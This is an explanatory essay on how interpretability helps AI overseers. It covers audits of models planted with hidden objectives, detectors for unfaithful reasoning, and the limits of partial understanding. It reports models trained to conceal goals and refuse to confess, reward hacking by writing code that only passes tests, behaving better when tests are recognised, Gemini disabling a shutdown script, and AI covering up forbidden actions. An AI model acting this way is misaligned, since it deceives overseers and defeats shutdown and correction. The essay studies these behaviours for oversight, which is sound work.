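Researchers can check an auditing method more easily when they have planted the problem themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers in an earlier study had trained to have a hidden aim. Its training texts described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

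An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known biases in reward models. Agents with the description method could discover this without access to the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the common cause.

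The result depends on the choice of layer, which a real auditor might get wrong. The descriptions mentioned reward models at a layer just before the middle of the model, but at a layer two-thirds of the way through they named particular biases and not the cause. The method also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. When agents could search just the early training texts, which contained the invented study, search alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

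It is also unclear where the information came from. The describing model started as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. An activation related to chocolate might have prompted it to mention the study, even if the activation itself contained nothing about reward models. The clue would help an auditor either way, but only information from the activation would show what the audited model was computing at that moment. Giving the describing model activations from an ordinary Haiku on the same recipe prompts would help settle this. If it still mentioned the study, the information probably came from its own weights.

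### Checking written reasoning against circuits

Descriptions of activations can suggest that written reasoning is incomplete, but they do not trace how the model reached its answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) compares written reasoning with circuits. It calls reasoning unfaithful if it does not reflect the process that led to the answer. Even a correct proof can be unfaithful, if the model reached its answer another way.

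Attribution graphs for every token of a long text would take too much computation, so the method selects a few tokens from each sentence. It first discards tokens that the model was almost certain to write, using the entropy

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of each possible token. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while one with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.06. The method then replaces each remaining token with an alternative and lets the model finish the sentence again. A token counts as important if the replacement changes the meaning of the sentence or the model's later predictions. This second step is useful because a model may be uncertain about a word like "so" or "then" without anything depending on it.

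For each sentence, the method uses transcoders to trace an attribution graph through the selected tokens, and a small neural network compresses the graph into a vector. The method also averages the model's activations over all the sentence's tokens to get a second vector. It then links the sentences of the whole text into two networks, one for each kind of vector, with stronger links between similar sentences. Finally, it calculates how much one network would have to change to match the other, and treats a large difference as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

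Shen and colleagues report better detection than the methods they compared it with on four datasets, using less computation than tracing full circuits. This is promising, since most earlier detectors examined only the text or the consistency of the answers. However, people labelled the test examples as faithful or unfaithful from observable signs, because nobody has a record of the true internal process. The results therefore measure agreement with those labels. If a model used a hidden method that left no such signs, the example would be wrongly labelled faithful, and a detector that caught it would be marked as wrong.

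The comparison is also less direct than its purpose suggests, because the vectors that represent the written text come from the model's activations, so both sides summarise internal computation. The transcoders can also misrepresent a mechanism, and their errors would carry over into the final score. An overseer might use that single number to decide which pieces of reasoning to examine first, but could not use it to identify which sentence is misleading or what the model did instead.

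## What an overseer can conclude from a partly understood model

An overseer has to decide whether a developer may train a model further or release it, but nobody fully understands any of the large models in wide use. Some people would trust a model once rules explain nearly all of its behaviour. Others answer that whatever matters most could be in the one part left unexplained. A more modest view is that partial understanding can answer particular questions about a model, even if it never justifies trusting the whole model.

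### Trusting a model because rules explain nearly all of it

The argument from coverage has four premises:

1. Legible rules reproduce what the model does in 99 percent of cases.
2. People have read the rules and found nothing harmful in them.
3. The other 1 percent of cases are too few to matter.
4. Future cases will resemble the ones already examined.

If all four premises hold, the overseer can trust the model. The second is easy to forget, but it is needed because a rule can reproduce harmful behaviour perfectly. For example, the rule that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death would have counted towards that model's coverage.

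The third premise treats cases as equally important, and this is where the argument usually fails. Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 cases and the rules reproduce its answer in 990,000 of them. In 100 cases the model makes a serious mistake, such as recommending a fatal dose of a drug, and all 100 are among the 10,000 that the rules don't explain. The model then fails in 0.01 percent of all cases but in 1 percent of the unexplained ones. An overseer who checks 300 cases at random can expect to find 300 × 0.0001 = 0.03 failures. The chance of finding even one is

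1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

so the check will almost certainly find nothing. If the overseer takes all 300 cases from the unexplained ones, the expected number of failures is 3, and the chance of finding at least one is about 95 percent. A random check would have to cover about 30,000 cases to do as well.

The advantage depends on where the failures are:

| Failures in the unexplained cases (out of 100) | Expected in 300 random cases | Expected in 300 unexplained cases | Chance that the second check finds any (%) |
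|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 3 | 95 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 78 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 26 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3 |

In the last row, the failures are spread evenly over all cases, so sampling the unexplained ones works no better than a random check. If every failure came from a bad rule, sampling the unexplained cases would work worse than a random check. The overseer can address this by reading the rules, which takes little effort because one bad rule can account for thousands of cases.

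A model's mistakes may well be concentrated where the explanation fails to predict its output. Zhang and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 small imply that the published circuit for the Mary and John task disagreed with the model on roughly 1,250 of 100,000 prompts, and that the model was wrong on about 750 of these. An overseer who checked only the disagreements would find a mistake about 60 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for random prompts. This case is unusually favourable because the circuit nearly always gives the right name, so disagreeing with it is almost the same as being wrong. An explanation that reproduced the model's systematic errors would not reveal them through disagreement.

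The overseer also has to know which cases the rules don't explain. A Hybrid Rule Set specifies these cases. For an ordinary network, someone has to run the rules alongside the model and compare the answers, and some answers will match by luck.

If coverage could be raised to 99.99 percent, only 100 of the million cases would be unexplained, and a person could read them all in a day. But this gain applies only to cases that have already happened. Simplified copies of a model often fail on new kinds of data, and users who want to misuse a model look for unusual inputs. If unexplained cases rose from 1 percent to 10 percent, and 1 percent of them still failed, failures per million would rise from 100 to 1,000 with no change to the model.

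*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. A short account of the model leaves out those cases first, and they are often where risks arise.

### The claim that partial understanding gives no assurance

The opposite argument starts from the same gap:

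1. Part of the model has no tested description.
2. Whatever matters most, such as a tendency to deceive overseers, may depend on that part.
3. An overseer has assurance only after ruling this out.

Partial understanding of a model therefore gives an overseer no assurance. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks whether someone would have to understand 90, 99, or 99.99 percent of a model before ruling out a circuit for deception. A researcher who has not found such a circuit may have missed it.

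The second premise is more than a bare possibility, because developers act on what their tools show. Suppose a model has ten faults and the tools can detect eight of them. If the developer retrains until the tools find nothing wrong, the two remaining faults are ones the tools cannot detect. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report analyses a training run in which something similar happened: training on the written reasoning left more shortcuts unmentioned. It is therefore riskier to assume good behaviour from the unexplained part of a heavily tested model than from the unexplained part of an untested one.

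One reader of Nanda's essay proposed that if people understand 99.9 percent of a model, they can run only that part and leave out the 0.1 percent where a deception circuit might be. In the drug example, the rules would answer 990,000 cases and doctors would answer the other 10,000. This works today for a system whose rules are written down, but it is a long way off for language models. Another commenter said that published explanations account for about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts they address. A further reply warned that sparse autoencoders can carry information nobody has noticed, for instance in the exact strengths of their features. It added that a 99.9 percent account would be a very long list of heuristics whose combined effect might surprise everyone.

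Small errors would also accumulate. If the understood part produced the same token as the model 99.9 percent of the time, independently at each step, it would reproduce a full 1,000-token response only 37 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Used on its own, the understood part would be a different system, which might be safer but would need its own evaluation.

An overseer can limit what the opaque part can do. If a model only proposes payments and a written rule blocks any payment above $1,000, the overseer knows the largest possible loss from one payment without understanding the model. Limits like this work for narrow tasks but are much harder to write for a model that gives advice or writes software, because nobody can list all the harmful outputs in advance.

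Partly understanding a model cannot make an overseer certain that it has no faults, but it can give them good reason to be more confident. If a search would probably have found a fault and didn't, that is some evidence that there is none. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such searches find faults that exist, which researchers can measure by planting faults themselves.

### Audits of models with planted faults

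The Haiku model that secretly exploited invented biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model without being told its hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and failed.

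This result was encouraging for people who want auditors to have more access, but the comparison included only one team without that access. It also didn't show how much the weights helped and how much the data did. The training texts described the invented biases outright, so a team could find the answer by searching for it. A developer whose model picked up a bad goal by accident would have no such texts.

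In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour with either documents that describe it or sample conversations that display it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The stricter method also penalised confessions directly. The agent questioned a model, used whatever tools it had, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

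With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by using another AI model to write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue, without examining the audited model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped on the easiest group of models, averaging 46.9 percent against 40.2 for chat. On models with the stricter training against confession, these tools made the agent perform slightly worse.

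These rates allow a rough calculation of what a clean audit is worth. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If an audit detects such objectives with probability d and never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after it finds nothing is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

| Audit | Detection rate (%) | Remaining chance of a hidden objective (%) |
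|---|---|---|
| Best tool on models trained with documents | 86.6 | 1.5 |
| Average over tools, easiest models | 51.3 | 5.1 |
| Average over tools, hardest models | 22.2 | 8.0 |

The first row uses the milder training against confession. Even the last row shows some evidence, so an overseer can learn something from partial understanding. But a fall from 10 percent to 8 would rarely change a decision. The calculation also overstates how useful the evidence is, because when an agent always makes ten guesses, someone still has to work out which of them, if any, is true.

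Nobody knows which row applies to a fault that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training best resembles that of future models, and that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. An overseer who quotes a detection rate should therefore say which planted faults it was measured on.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

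An accurate explanation can still fail to help the person who reads it. The best-known experiments on this are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). About 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. All versions gave practically the same predictions.

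Participants who saw the short formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow the model's advice more closely. Those who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for an apartment with an odd combination of rooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them. An unfaithful explanation can't be to blame, because the formula was the model.

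Another possible reason, which Hendrycks and Hiscott quote from the psychologist Bob Rehder, is that explaining things leads learners to search for general patterns, so they may overlook exceptions. An overseer looking for rare failures needs to pay attention to exceptions.

People react similarly to explanations that language models write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. The explanations gave support for the answers and did not describe the model's internal computation, so the study bears most directly on written reasoning. It suggests that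 a fluent explanation helps people less than something they can check.

AI auditors have similar trouble. One model in *AuditBench* cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. A sparse autoencoder showed the auditing agent features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In other runs, when the agent received summaries of a separate auditing program's conversations with the model, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent.

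The clues sometimes helped. For one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features prompted it to ask about AI policy. A tool's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to its value in an audit. Researchers have to test the tool with whoever will use it, including on cases where its output is misleading.

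### Using partial understanding for particular questions

Someone who gives up on trusting the whole model can still argue as follows:

1. Overseers face particular questions whose answers affect a decision.
2. A small part of the model can settle some of these questions, and an intervention can test it.
3. A better answer improves the decision even if the rest of the model stays opaque.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions of this sort, including whether a model is gaming its reward on a given input or really trying to solve the task, and whether it has an objective that it would not admit to. The argument suits the first question much better, because a single input involves a limited amount of computation. One confirmed example is enough to show that a model has a hidden objective, but ruling one out means accounting for everything the model might ever do,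 so the unexplained remainder becomes a problem again.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a case in which "partial understanding sufficed". When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent, and they did not need to know how the rest of Sonnet worked to find this out.

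Subtracting the direction might have caused some of the bad behaviour by disturbing the model, and the DeepMind researchers call checking for such side effects a core difficulty. Subtracting random directions of the same length would be one control. Even so, the experiment gave the overseer good reason not to accept the 0 percent rate, though it did not establish 8 percent as the true rate, because the intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. If the rate had stayed at 0, the overseer would have learned much less, since the direction might not have captured all the model's ways of recognising a test.

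Another objection is that looking inside is often unnecessary. The DeepMind researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This too was partial understanding confirmed by an intervention, but it needed no access to activations. The argument therefore supports using whatever method answers the question, and internal methods only where the written reasoning is missing or unreliable.

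The greatest danger is that an overseer treats a useful answer as a general guarantee. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Auditors can reduce this risk by reporting the question they asked, the inputs they tested and the kinds of fault their method has missed before.

### Where researchers and laboratories stand

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin rejects the choice between these arguments and says people should use models that are legible throughout. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and one that matches it 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent. Her best-known example uses a few short rules about age, sex and number of past offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and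 it is about as accurate as a proprietary scoring system.

Rudin's case is very strong for tables of meaningful facts, where an opaque model has little advantage over a legible one. It is harder to apply to language models, because nobody has built a legible one of comparable ability, and OpenAI's sparse transformers are far too inefficient to compete. Following Rudin's position would therefore mean keeping language models out of some decisions altogether.

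Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that people can explain a black box, but they would keep using it. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers identified a group of components involved in one task, but their account became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to find and adjust patterns spread over many neurons, such as a direction for honesty.

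Their argument about size is a good reason not to expect a short explanation of a whole model, but it is weaker against short answers to particular questions, since a huge model can still contain a rule as simple as the one for closing quotation marks. Their conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" also looks too strong after the Sonnet 4.5 audit, although that audit used a method close to the one they recommend.

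Nanda expects no current approach, internal or external, to give highly reliable evidence that a superintelligent system is safe. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability probably dead. He would use interpretability as one layer among several defences. Another layer helps to the extent that it catches models the others miss. Two methods that each miss 10 percent of deceptive models will both miss only 1 percent if their misses are independent, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same models.

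Google DeepMind's team based its research programme on this view in December 2025. It gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, and now judges methods by how well they do on concrete tasks, such as extracting a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The change followed a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders. The team had measured progress by reconstruction error, but learned little from this about what the tools were good for. It also tested a prediction that classifiers built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false.

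Critics fear the field will stop trying to understand anything. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete with simpler methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. The DeepMind researchers accept that some people should do open-ended science, but expect too many to choose it because they enjoy it. They also point out that a task can test understanding directly, such as finding the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving. Such tasks meet much of the objection, though they still favour questions that people can already pose.

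Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks and now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words and to find the causes of particular incidents, while continuing some basic science.

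Lindsey's reasons have more to do with need than with disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The shift toward unwritten reasoning complicates DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first. Reading the written reasoning solved the shutdown puzzle, but this method will solve fewer puzzles as models write down less of their reasoning.

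Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people still work full-time on fully understanding models, and names Lee Sharkey, David Bau, Chris Olah and Leo Gao among them. The best reason to continue is the argument about the unexplained remainder. If only a nearly complete account could rule out a hidden fault, no collection of partial answers will replace it. These researchers also have more to work with than they did a year earlier, thanks to the 2026 findings on readable neurons. The DeepMind team itself calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several.

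The obvious obstacle is the amount of labour. One commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that many AI systems working as researchers in a data centre could do it, which is no longer far-fetched, since AI agents already write descriptions of neurons and carry out audits. People would still have to check the resulting account, which might run to millions of entries, or else trust AI researchers whose own computation they only partly understand.
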